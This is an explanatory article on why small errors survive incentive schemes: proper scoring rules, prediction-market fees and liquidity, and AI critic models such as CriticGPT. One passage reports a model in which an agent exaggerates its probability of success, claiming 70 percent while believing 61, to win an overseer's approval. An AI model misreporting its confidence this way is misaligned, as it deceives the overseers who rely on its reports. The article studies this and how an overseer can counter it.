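# When small errors are not worth correcting: the precision limits of markets, scoring rules and AI critics

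## What is incentive-based elicitation, and why can an error survive it?

Incentive-based elicitation means getting information from a person or an AI system by making their reward depend on how accurate the information is. Meteorologists and economists use it to get honest forecasts, prediction markets use it to turn bets into probabilities, and AI companies use it to train models that look for mistakes in other models' work. In each case, some errors can survive because they are too small for the reward to justify correcting them.

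Suppose a contract pays $1 if bitcoin is above a certain price in six months, and nothing otherwise. It sells for 50 cents, which people read as a 50 percent chance. One trader knows that the right figure is 52 percent. If she buys 100 contracts for $50, she will get back $52 on average, a gain of $2. Polymarket, a large prediction market, charged $1.75 for buying that many contracts from an offer already on the book, at the crypto rates it applied until 20 November 2026. That leaves her 25 cents. Her $51.75 is also tied up for six months, when it could have earned about a dollar in a savings account at 4 percent a year. So she does better not to trade, and the price stays two points too low. A flat fee of two cents a contract, which InGame lists for the broker Robinhood as of late August 2026, would by itself have taken the whole $2.

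### Scoring rules, markets and critics

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment. An obvious formula can reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a forecaster who thinks tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70 percent, cloudy with 20 and rainy with 10, and who earns the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She earns 0.54 on average if she reports honestly (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1), but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sunshine.

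Under a proper scoring rule, stating one's true probability gives the highest expected payment. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) distinguishes rules under which honesty is at least as good as any other report from strictly proper rules, under which honesty is the only best report. Here, as in Neyman's work, "proper" always means strictly proper, since otherwise a rule that always pays zero would qualify.

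Two proper rules are standard. For a yes-or-no event to which the forecaster gives probability x, they pay:

- quadratic: 1 − (1 − x)² if the event happens, and 1 − x² if it does not;
- logarithmic: ln x if the event happens, and ln(1 − x) if it does not.

Brier published the quadratic score in 1950 and Good the logarithmic one in 1952, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Adding a constant to either score, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the best report unchanged. The stake is the multiplier that converts a score into money. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect the following, per unit of stake, from five different reports.

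| Probability reported | Paid the probability itself | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.7500 | −0.693 |
| 68% | 0.572 | 0.7896 | −0.612 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.580 | 0.7900 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.660 | 0.7500 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.7000 | minus infinity |

Honest reporting has the highest expected score under both proper rules, but its margin in the second row is small. If a forecaster believes p and reports x, the expected quadratic score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − x)². Only the last term depends on the report, so a misreport lowers the expected score by the square of its size. On a stake of $100, a forecaster loses four cents by misreporting by two points and $4 by misreporting by twenty. Neyman points out that an honest forecaster loses the same amount by holding a mistaken belief, so someone who believes 68 percent can gain only four cents by finding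 out that the answer is 70.

A prediction market lets anyone trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Polymarket uses an order book. When one person bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, the exchange holds the combined dollar and gives each of them one side of the bet (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, 2025). Other markets use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by a formula after each trade. In both kinds of market, a trader who thinks the price is too low buys, which pushes it up. If she is right, she earns, on average, the difference between the contract's expected payout and what she paid.

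A critic is an AI model trained or prompted to point out errors in another model's or a person's work. A flag is the critic's report that something is wrong, and the overseer is the person or system that judges the work and acts on the flags. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic built at OpenAI that read a programming question and its answer and wrote comments on the faults it found. Contractors rated the comments, the researchers trained a second model to predict those ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write comments that the second model scored highly. Raters can miss a bug or see one that isn't there, so for most of the training data contractors first inserted a bug into the code, which gave them a known error to check the comments against. Even so, the reward depends on human judgement, which is a less reliable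 standard than the public event that settles a bet. The standard is less reliable still when the overseer is less capable than the system under review. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, a strong model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges.

### What a correction has to earn

A reward gives forecasters, traders and critics reason to correct an error only if it exceeds the cost of making the correction. The correction threshold is the smallest error for which it does. In a market, the no-arbitrage band is the range of prices around the right one within which no trade earns back its costs, so its width depends on those costs. People sometimes fix mistakes without a reward, out of pride or irritation. The threshold also doesn't limit the size of errors that nobody has noticed.

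Fees are the easiest cost to see. They usually grow in proportion to the amount traded, so a confident trader cannot make them matter less by trading more.

The effort needed to make a correction is roughly the same whether the correction is large or small. McAleese and colleagues' contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, took around fifty minutes to write a critique of one answer. That much work isn't worth the four cents in the scoring example. If the stake were ten thousand times larger, at $1 million, correcting the same two points would earn $400 and would probably get some attention.

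Tying up capital has a cost that outsiders tend to forget, and it can deter traders from correcting a small pricing error. For months, Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and the No side sold for about 96 cents, which implies a 4 percent chance that he would. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, suggest that this price reflects the cost of tying up money. A buyer of $1,000 worth of No would have earned about 4.2 percent, but only after locking the money up for most of a year. Traders could be all but certain of the outcome and still have better uses for their cash. Some platforms now pay interest on locked balances, which offsets part of this cost.

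A critic uses computation and takes up the overseer's time with each flag, and its training may penalize false flags. Unlike a trader, it pays no brokerage and ties up no money.

### Arbitrage and bets on a belief

The bitcoin trader's bet was a good one, but she would still have lost it 48 times in 100. Arbitrage in the strict sense removes that risk. The trader buys Yes and No together for less than a dollar, and one of them must pay a dollar. The same trade works in a market with many outcomes if one contract on each costs less than a dollar in total. If the prices of Yes and No add up to more than a dollar, she can buy a new pair from the exchange for $1 and sell both contracts. She needs no opinion about the event for any of these trades. A market free of arbitrage therefore has prices that are consistent with one another but may all be wrong. The bitcoin prices, 50 cents for Yes and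 50 cents for No, add up to exactly a dollar even though the trader's bet had a 52% chance of winning.

Trading costs can stop traders from correcting either kind of mispricing. If Yes and No each sell for 49 cents, buying both guarantees a profit of two cents before fees. At the fee rate in the bitcoin example, the two purchases incur about 3.5 cents in fees, so the gap stays open. Having to wait for settlement matters too. Polymarket lets traders convert certain bundles of No contracts into cash and other contracts before the event settles, but it has no matching conversion for bundles of Yes. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found mispricing concentrated on the Yes side, where a trader usually has to hold a complete set until settlement. This is what we would expect if locking up money discourages traders even when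 the profit is guaranteed.

Of the two, only arbitrage is riskless in theory, and even it carries a little risk in practice. Saguillo and colleagues note that the purchases are separate orders. If one goes through and the other fails, the trader is left with an ordinary bet.

Estimates of how often such gaps open vary widely. Saguillo and colleagues found at least one in 7,051 of the 17,218 yes-or-no questions they examined on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, found only seven gaps that a trader could have used during play, across 3,042 basketball markets over a month in early 2026. Their median duration was 3.6 seconds. Much of the difference probably comes from method. Saguillo and colleagues worked from completed trades and carried the last price forward for up to two and a half hours, so the two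 prices they compared may never have been available at the same time. Cheng and colleagues recorded the offers themselves, which better shows what a trader could have done. However, they covered only basketball, and their snapshots came several seconds apart, so they would have missed any gap that opened and closed between them.

Arbitrage opportunities are visible immediately because the prices don't add up. Nothing in a price shows that it is wrong about the world, however, so a researcher can detect a two-point bias only across many settled questions.

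### Small in probability, in reward and in harm

"Small error" can mean that the stated probability is close to the right one, that correcting it pays little, or that it does little damage to whoever relies on the answer. An error can be small in one of these senses without being small in the others.

An engineer might put the chance that a dam fails this year at 0.1 percent when the right figure is 2.1 percent. The error is two percentage points, the same as in the bitcoin market, and the quadratic rule gives it the same penalty, 0.0004 of the stake. But for the people living below the dam, the risk is twenty-one times what the engineer reported. The logarithmic rule gives a larger penalty of 0.044, nearly fifty times the penalty for a forecaster who says 68 percent and should have said 70. Neyman recommends this rule where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities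 matters. But it would give the same penalty for the same mistake about a vending machine, because the score depends only on probabilities and outcomes, not on how much harm a failure would do.

Correcting a large error in a market's probability can also pay almost nothing, because few people are offering to trade at the wrong price. Cheng and colleagues studied arbitrage between related basketball contracts, such as one on a team winning and one on the same team winning by a given margin. In 76.9 percent of cases, the offers on the order book ran out early, at an average of 14.8 contracts. A trader who corrected a ten-cent error on fifteen contracts would earn $1.50 before fees.

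Reward can fail to match harm in a different way when a critic earns the same for every valid comment. One answer that McAleese and colleagues show is a short function meant to keep users inside a single directory. It checks only how the file path begins, so a directory with a similar name gets through, and an attacker could read files that should be out of reach. The fault is a few characters long, and the critic gains no more by reporting it than by complaining about a variable name. The researchers ran into this problem when they designed their ratings and had to ask which is better, a critique that finds a serious bug and adds a false claim, or one that makes two minor quibbles and no mistakes. They eventually asked contractors separately about missed severe problems, invented bugs and nitpicks, along with an overall rating of helpfulness.

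Whether an error gets corrected depends on how much reward the correction earns, but the user of an answer cares about how much harm the error would do. The two match only if someone has set the stake in proportion to the harm. In an open market nobody sets the stake, so the reward for a correction depends on how much other people are willing to trade.

### Two meanings of precision

Neyman uses "precision" to mean how well informed a forecast is. In his model, an expert must state the chance that a biased coin lands heads, and she may first flip it as often as she likes at a fixed cost per flip. If she says one half without flipping, she is reporting her belief honestly, and Neyman calls her forecast accurate. It is also imprecise, because a few hundred flips would have brought her much closer to the truth.

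In work on critics, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real errors that the critic flags. Suppose a program contains ten bugs and a critic raises eight flags, six of them correct. Its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent. If told to report every suspicion, it might raise thirty flags, nine of them correct, which would raise recall to 90 percent but lower precision to 30 percent. OpenAI describes using written guidelines to adjust this trade-off in its later code reviewers, with instructions that range from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible.

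From here on, "precision" alone means how close an elicited answer is to the right one, and "flag precision" means the share of flags that are right. Neither measures harm. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes nitpicks as small, unhelpful complaints, but a nitpick can still be true. A critic that raised only true nitpicks could have a flag precision of 100 percent without flagging a single serious bug.

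## How large must an error be before correcting it pays?

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster's loss grows with the square of her error. Most proper scoring rules behave this way when errors are small, so correcting a small error earns her very little. She has no incentive to correct errors so small that the correction would cost more than it earns.

### The loss from a small error

Let G(p) be the score an honest forecaster expects when she believes an event has probability p. If she reports q instead, she receives one payment if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Her expected score is the average of the two payments, weighted by p and 1 − p. For a given report q, that average is a straight line when plotted against p. The line meets the curve G at p = q, where the report is honest, and it can't rise above the curve anywhere else, because no report beats an honest one. So the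 line is the tangent to the curve at q, and the forecaster loses the gap between the two:

loss = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q)

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) treats it as a measure of how wrong a report is. Close to q, a smooth curve is roughly G(q) + G′(q)(p − q) + ½G″(q)(p − q)², where G″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The first two terms cancel against the tangent, which leaves:

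loss ≈ ½G″ × (p − q)²

Halving an error cuts the loss to a quarter, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Under the quadratic rule, G″ is 2 everywhere and the loss is exactly (p − q)². Under the logarithmic rule, G″ is 1/(p(1 − p)) and the loss is about (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). That is 2(p − q)² when p is 50 percent, and nearly three times as much for the same error when p is 10 percent.

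The approximation is inaccurate when the error is large compared with the probability. For the engineer who put a dam's risk of failure at 0.1 percent when it was 2.1 percent, the approximation gives a logarithmic loss of about 0.01, but the true loss is 0.044.

The squared-error estimate also requires a smooth scoring rule. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) assume that G″ is continuous and positive, which holds for both standard rules. They point out that a strictly proper rule can have zero curvature at isolated reports. Near such a report, small errors lower the expected score by even less than the squared-error estimate. If G has a kink, an error that crosses it lowers the expected score in proportion to the error's size. A designer could put a kink at the probability where precision matters most, but small errors elsewhere would then tend to lower the score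 less.

### Setting the loss against a fixed cost

Suppose a correction costs c, however large the error, and the stake is b. Correcting an error of size d gains the forecaster b × ½G″d². This equals c when

d = √(2c / (b × G″))

Under the quadratic rule, correcting an error pays only if the error exceeds the square root of the ratio of the correction's cost to the stake. Halving this threshold therefore requires four times the stake or a quarter of the cost. With a $100 stake and a $1 cost, errors of up to ten percentage points are not worth correcting.

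The same square root determines how far it pays to exaggerate. Lovén and Tarkoma study an agent whose report is scored for accuracy but also decides whether the agent may act. Say the stake is $100 under the quadratic rule, permission is worth $1 to the agent, and the overseer wants to approve only actions with at least a 70 percent chance of success. If the overseer approves every report of 70 percent or more, an agent that believes 61 percent will claim 70, because the lie costs it only 81 cents. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer can fix this by raising the threshold to the highest report that an agent at exactly 70 percent can make without losing money, which here is 80 percent. Agents between 70 and 80 percent then claim 80 and agents below 70 don't, so the overseer approves the right actions even though many of the reports are wrong.

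All of this assumes that forecasters respond to expected payments, and people often don't. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) tested a proper scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a prize. When the researchers told participants exactly how the incentives worked, more than 40 percent of reports were false, and only 15 percent of participants were consistently truthful. Participants told the truth most often when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. The researchers attribute the false reports to a biased perception of the incentives. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular methods of this kind discourage honesty in practice. The formula probably describes professional traders and software better than volunteers in a laboratory.

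### The logarithmic market scoring rule

A scoring rule pays one forecaster, but Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a way for any number of people to share one. A sponsor posts an opening probability. Anyone can then replace the current probability with her own if she pays the previous person's score. She receives her own score in return, so she earns the difference between the two. In the logarithmic version, moving the probability from q to r earns b × ln(r/q) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. Here b is the stake, which writers on markets call the liquidity parameter.

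Traders don't need to know that they are using a scoring rule. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, show how an automated market maker can offer the same bets as ordinary contracts. If traders hold y contracts on Yes and n on No, the market maker computes

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each buyer the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of Yes is e^(y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets.

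With b = 100 and a price of 50 cents, a trader who believes the probability is 60 percent buys about 40.5 contracts for $22.31, which raises the price to 60 cents. She gains $18.23 if the event happens and loses the $22.31 if it doesn't, so she expects an average profit of $2.01. She stops there because another contract would cost more than the 60 cents she thinks it is worth.

The square arises in the example because the number of contracts she buys and her average profit on each both grow in proportion to the error, since she pays an average of about 55 cents, halfway between the old price and the new. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (Nueve and Waggoner, 2025) splits such a payment into the cost of the contracts at the opening price, here $20.27, and a "curvature fee", here $2.04. Unlike a broker's fee, the curvature fee becomes negligible on a very small purchase, so it doesn't stop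 her from buying until the price reaches her estimate. To buy that far, she must be indifferent to risk and care only about the current trade, as *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) specifies for the AI traders in its experimental market.

A trader's expected gain from correcting a price is about b(p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), where p is the right probability and q is the price she finds. If the correction costs her c, she makes it only when the error is larger than √(2p(1 − p)c/b). At p = 0.5 and c = $1, this threshold is √(1/(2b)). With b = 100, errors of up to about seven percentage points go uncorrected.

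The sponsor pays for the corrections. Each trader pays the previous trader's score, so the intermediate payments cancel and the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people traded in between. In a two-outcome market that opens at 50 percent, the sponsor loses at most b × ln 2, or about $69 when b is 100. This happens when traders become certain and turn out to be right. If the market opens with N equally likely outcomes, the maximum loss is b × ln N.

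| b | Errors that survive at 50%, if a correction costs $1 | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | up to 7.1 points | $69 |
| 400 | up to 3.5 points | $277 |
| 1,250 | up to 2 points | $866 |
| 5,000 | up to 1 point | $3,466 |
| 20,000 | up to half a point | $13,863 |

The thresholds in the table are lower limits. With b = 5,000, a trader who moves the price from 49 to 50 cents buys 200 contracts for $99 and expects to gain $1, which barely covers her cost. Anyone who dislikes risking $99 will wait for a larger error.

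A sponsor usually pays much less than the maximum. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the average loss as b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between closing and opening prices, if the closing prices are the right probabilities. This is the gap between curve and tangent described earlier, for the logarithmic rule. A market with b = 5,000 that opens at 50 percent and closes at 60 costs its sponsor about $101 on average. Hanson notes that sponsors minimize their expected loss by opening at their own best estimate, but this can raise the worst-case loss. If the market opens at 10 percent and the event happens, a sponsor with b = 5,000 can lose up to $11,513.

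*Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) describes the trade-off that makes b hard to choose in practice. If b is too small, tiny trades move the price a long way. If it is too large, the price barely moves and the operator takes on a large subsidy. An operator whose users create many different questions would have to choose a suitable b for each one.

A different formula can reduce the sponsor's worst-case loss only to a point. Chen and Pennock prove a minimum for any market maker that treats the outcomes symmetrically and maintains a given depth at every price. For two outcomes and a $1 cost, their bound implies that the sponsor must risk at least about $2,500 to keep the threshold at one point or less at all prices. A market based on the quadratic rule achieves this minimum. The logarithmic version can lose $966 more, but its threshold narrows towards the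 extremes, to about 0.6 points at a probability of 10 percent. Chen and Pennock also prove that, for a fixed maximum loss, no market maker can be deeper than another at every price.

### Paying to look

So far the trader has known how wrong the price was, but often she has to spend the $1 to find out. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), an agent buys information only if she expects it to improve her score by more than it costs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, shows that for the logarithmic rule this expected improvement is b times the mutual information between the evidence and the event, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In that sense, b is the price the sponsor offers per unit of information.

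Suppose b is 100, the price is 50 cents, and a document would move the trader's estimate to either 57 or 43 percent with equal probability. Reading it is worth 98 cents to her, so she won't pay $1 for it.

Now suppose the document has a 10 percent chance of revealing a twenty-point error, equally likely in either direction, and otherwise confirms the price. Correcting the error would earn her $8.23, so a 10 percent chance of finding it is worth 82 cents. She doesn't read the document, so the error, if there is one, remains even though it is nearly three times the threshold in the table. A forecaster who can gather evidence gradually and choose when to stop needs a different calculation.

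### Why higher stakes don't overcome a fee

A fee on each contract affects the trader differently from a fixed cost. Say she knows that a contract is worth 50 cents, and she pays a fee of two cents on each one she buys. She buys as long as the price is below 48 cents. At 48, price and fee together equal the contract's value, so she stops and leaves the price two points too low. If the price had been too high, she would have bought No contracts until the price of Yes fell to 52. A fee of f per contract therefore leaves a no-arbitrage band that extends f on each side of the right price. A larger b lets her buy more contracts before the price reaches 48, and so earn more, but she stops at the same place. (On real exchanges the fee per contract often varies with the price, and then the width of the band varies too.)

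A fixed cost, by contrast, doesn't affect where she stops. She pays the same $1 whether she buys one contract or forty, so if she trades at all, she trades until the price is right. The table shows where she leaves the price when the right price is 50 cents.

| Price she finds | $1 fixed cost, b = 100 | $1 fixed cost, b = 5,000 | 2-cent fee, any b | Both costs, b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
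| 47 | 47 | 50 | 48 | 47 |
| 44 | 44 | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

When she faces both costs, she acts only if the error is at least about nine points, which is roughly the sum of the two thresholds. Even then, she leaves two points uncorrected.

Research on portfolios finds the same contrast. *Trading with Small Price Impact* (2014) considers investors who want to hold a certain mix of assets. Those who pay a fixed cost per trade wait until their holdings have drifted far enough from the target, then return to it in one trade. Those who pay a proportional cost trade just enough to bring their holdings back to the edge of an acceptable range. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) illustrates how a fixed cost matters less as the sums grow. For an investor with $5,000, a $1 charge has about the same effect as a proportional cost of 2.3 percent. For one with $100,000,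 the equivalent is about 0.24 percent.

*Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* (Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden, 2023) proves that traders correcting an automated market maker's price stop at the edge of the band. The paper models cryptocurrency exchanges, where the right price is visible on another exchange and traders can act only when the blockchain adds a new block of transactions. With a fee of 0.3 percent, a price that typically moves 5 percent a day and a block every twelve seconds, its formula implies that an arbitrageur finds a trade worth making in about 12 percent of blocks. In the other blocks, the price is inside the band and nobody corrects it.

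Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, show how to convert the standard kind of automated exchange into a prediction market and back. Their proof covers markets without fees, but traders have the same reason to stop at the edge of the band in both kinds of market.

Milionis and colleagues leave out the fixed charge for using the blockchain itself. *Riemannian Geometry of Optimal Rebalancing in Dynamic Weight Automated Market Makers* (2026) includes this charge and finds that it widens the band. Where the charge is high, it can matter more than the exchange's fee.

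A market can make a flat fee work like a proportional one by limiting the size of each trade. In *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017), traders pay a flat fee per trade and can buy at most one contract at a time. They are guaranteed an expected profit once their belief differs from the price by twice the fee. A deeper market doesn't help them because they can't spread the fee over a larger purchase.

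### The cheapest informed trader

Traders with lower costs can profit from correcting smaller errors. Suppose three traders know that a price should be 50 cents in a market with b = 100 and no fees. A consultant who values the time it takes to place a bet at $25 would ignore any error smaller than about 31 points. A hobbyist with a cost of $1 would act at seven points, and a trader whose program trades at a cost of one cent would act at 0.7 points. While the program is running, the other two never see an error large enough to be worth correcting. The lowest-cost trader therefore determines how far the price can stray, provided that she knows the right price and has the money to move it. Where fees matter most, the limit depends on the lowest fee that any informed trader pays.

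The size of error worth correcting depends on competition. Milionis and colleagues assume that arbitrageurs take any profit at once because a rival would otherwise take it, and they note that a monopolist might earn more by waiting for a larger error. But competition also reduces the reward for investigating. If three people each spend $1 on the same investigation, the first to trade collects the profit and the other two each lose their $1.

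### If prices revealed everything

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, conclude that prices must stay wrong by enough to compensate the people who study them. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, a trader who paid for information would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, prices would contain no information, and the first person to buy some could profit from it, so neither situation can last.

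In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. They can pay c to learn part of the risky asset's return, and the rest is chance. Traders are alike and dislike risk. They know how prices normally relate to returns, so those who don't buy the information try to infer it from the price. They can't do this perfectly because the asset's supply also varies at random, so a high price could reflect either good news or short supply. More traders buy the information until those who have it are no better off, after paying for it, than those who don't.

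In the model, as long as some traders buy the information and others don't, the variance that the price leaves unexplained in the discoverable part of the return equals the variance of the chance part times (e^(2ac) − 1), where a measures aversion to risk and c is the cost of the information. When c is small, this unexplained variance is nearly proportional to c, so the typical error, which is its square root, grows roughly with the square root of the cost, as it does under a scoring rule. More random variation in supply doesn't make the price less informative, because it raises the profit from being informed and draws in just enough extra buyers of information to offset the effect.

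The result depends on traders taking prices as given, with each assuming that the price will be just as informative whether or not she buys the information. The main reply is Jackson's (1991) *Equilibrium, Price Formation, and the Value of Private Information*, which shows that if traders take into account their own effect on the price, some can find it worthwhile to pay for information even though the price reveals all of it. *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Muendler, 2007) likewise finds that traders may buy information under fully revealing prices if there are finitely many of them, rather than infinitely many who each have a negligible effect.

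Hanson's market avoids the paradox in a similar way. The trader who moves the price from 50 to 60 cents is paid for the move, so it doesn't matter to her that the new price reveals her information to everyone. The sponsor provides her profit. Without a sponsor, it has to come from other traders, who may be betting for fun, hedging a risk or mistaken. In either case, she must expect to earn more than the information costs. So although these replies show that a price can reveal everything traders have learned, there may be things worth knowing that no trader has learned.

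*On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) offers another solution, in which people will pay for information as long as the asset's value differs enough from person to person. This seems to apply less to prediction markets, where a winning contract pays everyone the same dollar. It might apply to a farmer who bets on drought to insure a crop, since that dollar is worth more to her in a dry year.

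## How far do trading fees let prediction market prices stray?

A flat fee per contract leaves a no-arbitrage band of the same width at every price. Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States, and Polymarket both use a formula that charges less for contracts near 0 or 100 cents:

fee per contract = rate × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the price in dollars. Kalshi's standard rate is 7 percent, which comes to 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and 0.63 cents on a 10-cent one. Polymarket's rate depends on the subject. In late November 2026, it was 5 percent on elections, sports, finance and technology, 1 percent on economics, weather, culture and most crypto markets, and zero on geopolitics. The bitcoin trader, who would have paid $1.75 in fees on her hundred contracts before 20 November, now pays 25 cents. After subtracting the fee and the dollar of interest she gives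 up, she expects to gain about 75 cents, so she trades.

Takers, the traders who accept an offer already on the book, pay these fees. Makers, who post the offers, pay less or nothing. A taker who knows the right probability stops buying when the price plus the fee reaches that probability, which gives the following bands, in cents.

| Fee on the taker | Right price 50 | Right price 10 | Right price 1 |
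|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, 7% formula | 48.25 to 51.75 | 9.40 to 10.67 | 0.94 to 1.07 |
| Polymarket, 5% formula | 48.75 to 51.25 | 9.57 to 10.47 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Polymarket, 1% formula | 49.75 to 50.25 | 9.91 to 10.09 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Flat 2 cents, as at Robinhood | 48 to 52 | 8 to 12 | 0 to 3 |

At Kalshi's standard rate, fees alone let a price near 50 cents stray by less than two cents. Makers can narrow that further. If the right price is 50 cents and the best offer to sell is 49, no taker on Kalshi will buy, but someone can post a bid at 48 and wait. She risks that nobody accepts, or that somebody accepts only after news has turned against her. The bands in the table therefore limit how far a price can stray before somebody corrects it immediately, and patient traders may correct smaller errors.

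### What rounding and flat fees do to long shots

Kalshi's formula burdens long shots less than a flat fee would, but the fee is still a larger share of their price, at 6.3 percent for a 10-cent contract and 3.5 percent for a 50-cent one. Rounding up to the next cent widens this gap for very small purchases. According to 0xinsider's *Kalshi Fees Explained*, which uses the February 2026 schedule, the fee on a single contract is one cent at a price of 10 cents and two cents at a price of 50. For a single 1-cent contract, the formula gives a fee of 0.07 cents, and rounding it up to a cent doubles what the buyer pays.

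The effect disappears quickly as the order grows. The fee on a hundred 1-cent contracts is 7 cents, almost exactly what the formula gives. A trader also doesn't lose money when her order is filled in pieces. According to Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the exchange keeps ordinary members' balances in whole cents, adds up the excess charged across all the pieces of an order and refunds it a cent at a time.

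A flat fee per contract takes a larger share of the stake when the price is low. Kalshi used to charge makers 0.25 cents a contract on some markets, which InGame points out was a quarter of the stake for anyone trading at 1 cent. Suppose a golfer has a 1.2 percent chance of winning a tournament. A maker who buys the contract at 1 cent expects to gain 0.2 cents before the fee and lose 0.05 cents after it. A larger order doesn't help, because the fee applies to every contract. The professional bettor Rufus Peabody complained about golf in particular, since a tournament has many players and most of them are long shots.

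In July 2025, Kalshi replaced the maker's flat charge with its usual formula at a quarter of the taker's rate, or 1.75 percent. The maker's fee on the golfer falls to less than 0.02 cents before rounding, so the bid is once again worth making. The change lowered the maker's fee at prices below about 17 cents and above about 83 cents, and raised it in between. At 50 cents, the fee rose from 0.25 to 0.44 cents.

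Some other platforms still charge flat fees, though they may call them something else. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees* reports that FanDuel Predicts takes 2 percent of the potential payout. Because every winning contract pays a dollar, the fee is 2 cents a contract at any price, so a contract worth 1 cent could trade at 3 cents without anyone being able to profit by correcting the price.

### PredictIt's fee on profit

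PredictIt, a market in political contracts that Victoria University of Wellington set up in 2014, took 10 percent of the profit on each successful contract and 5 percent of any money withdrawn, but charged nothing for trading. DeFi Rate still listed both rates after November 2025, and PredictIt's help pages still describe fees on profits and withdrawals.

A trader who pays 98 cents for a contract that is certain to win makes two cents, of which PredictIt keeps 0.2. When she withdraws the remaining 99.8 cents, PredictIt takes another 5 percent, leaving her with 94.8 cents, about 3.2 less than she paid. To break even, she would have to buy at about 94.5 cents. A contract on something that had already happened could therefore stay more than five points too cheap if every potential buyer had to deposit money to buy it and withdraw the money afterwards.

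Regular traders left their money in the account and reused it many times, so the withdrawal fee mattered less to them. The 10 percent fee on profits alone would never have stopped them from buying a sure thing, since they would still have kept 90 percent of the gain. It did matter for uncertain bets, because it reduced winnings without reducing losses. When an event has an even chance, the fee stops a trader from paying more than 47.4 cents for either side, so the price can sit anywhere from 47.4 to 52.6 cents without giving traders a reason to correct it.

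Arbitrage between candidates suffered more. Stershic and Gujral (2020), in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, give an example from 6 April 2016, when traders were bidding a total of $1.21 for contracts on eight people who might win the presidency. Only one of them could win. Anyone who sold one contract on each would collect $1.21 and pay out at most a dollar. But PredictIt charged its fee on every contract that made money and gave no credit for the one that lost, which cut the guaranteed profit from 21 cents to 9.1. (By selling slightly more contracts on the likelier candidates, a careful trader could raise it to 13.)

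If the cheapest candidate trades at 1 cent, selling equal numbers of contracts on every candidate is profitable only when the bids add up to at least $1.11. The candidates' implied chances of winning could therefore add up to 111 percent without anyone having a reason to bring the total down. Stershic and Gujral show that the total would fall back towards $1 if PredictIt applied its fee to the whole set of contracts.

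To see whether this happened, they compared PredictIt with the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange that charges a one-time $5 deposit fee and nothing on trades or profits. They used daily closing prices to estimate what a seller could have got, and counted the days on which the prices of all candidates added up to more than $1. The table gives the number of days on which the total was more than $1.10, and the number on which a trader could still have made more than ten cents after the profit fee.

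| Market | Days observed | Excess over 10 cents | Profit over 10 cents after fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt 2016, Democratic nomination | 664 | 347 | 250 |
| PredictIt 2016, Republican nomination | 664 | 479 | 380 |
| PredictIt 2016, presidency | 782 | 640 | 407 |
| PredictIt 2020, Democratic nomination | 462 | 349 | 14 |
| PredictIt 2020, Republican nomination | 462 | 0 | 0 |
| PredictIt 2020, presidency | 462 | 289 | 0 |
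| Iowa 2016, Democratic nomination | 183 | 2 | 2 |
| Iowa 2016, Republican nomination | 176 | 7 | 7 |
| Iowa 2016, presidency | 707 | 4 | 4 |

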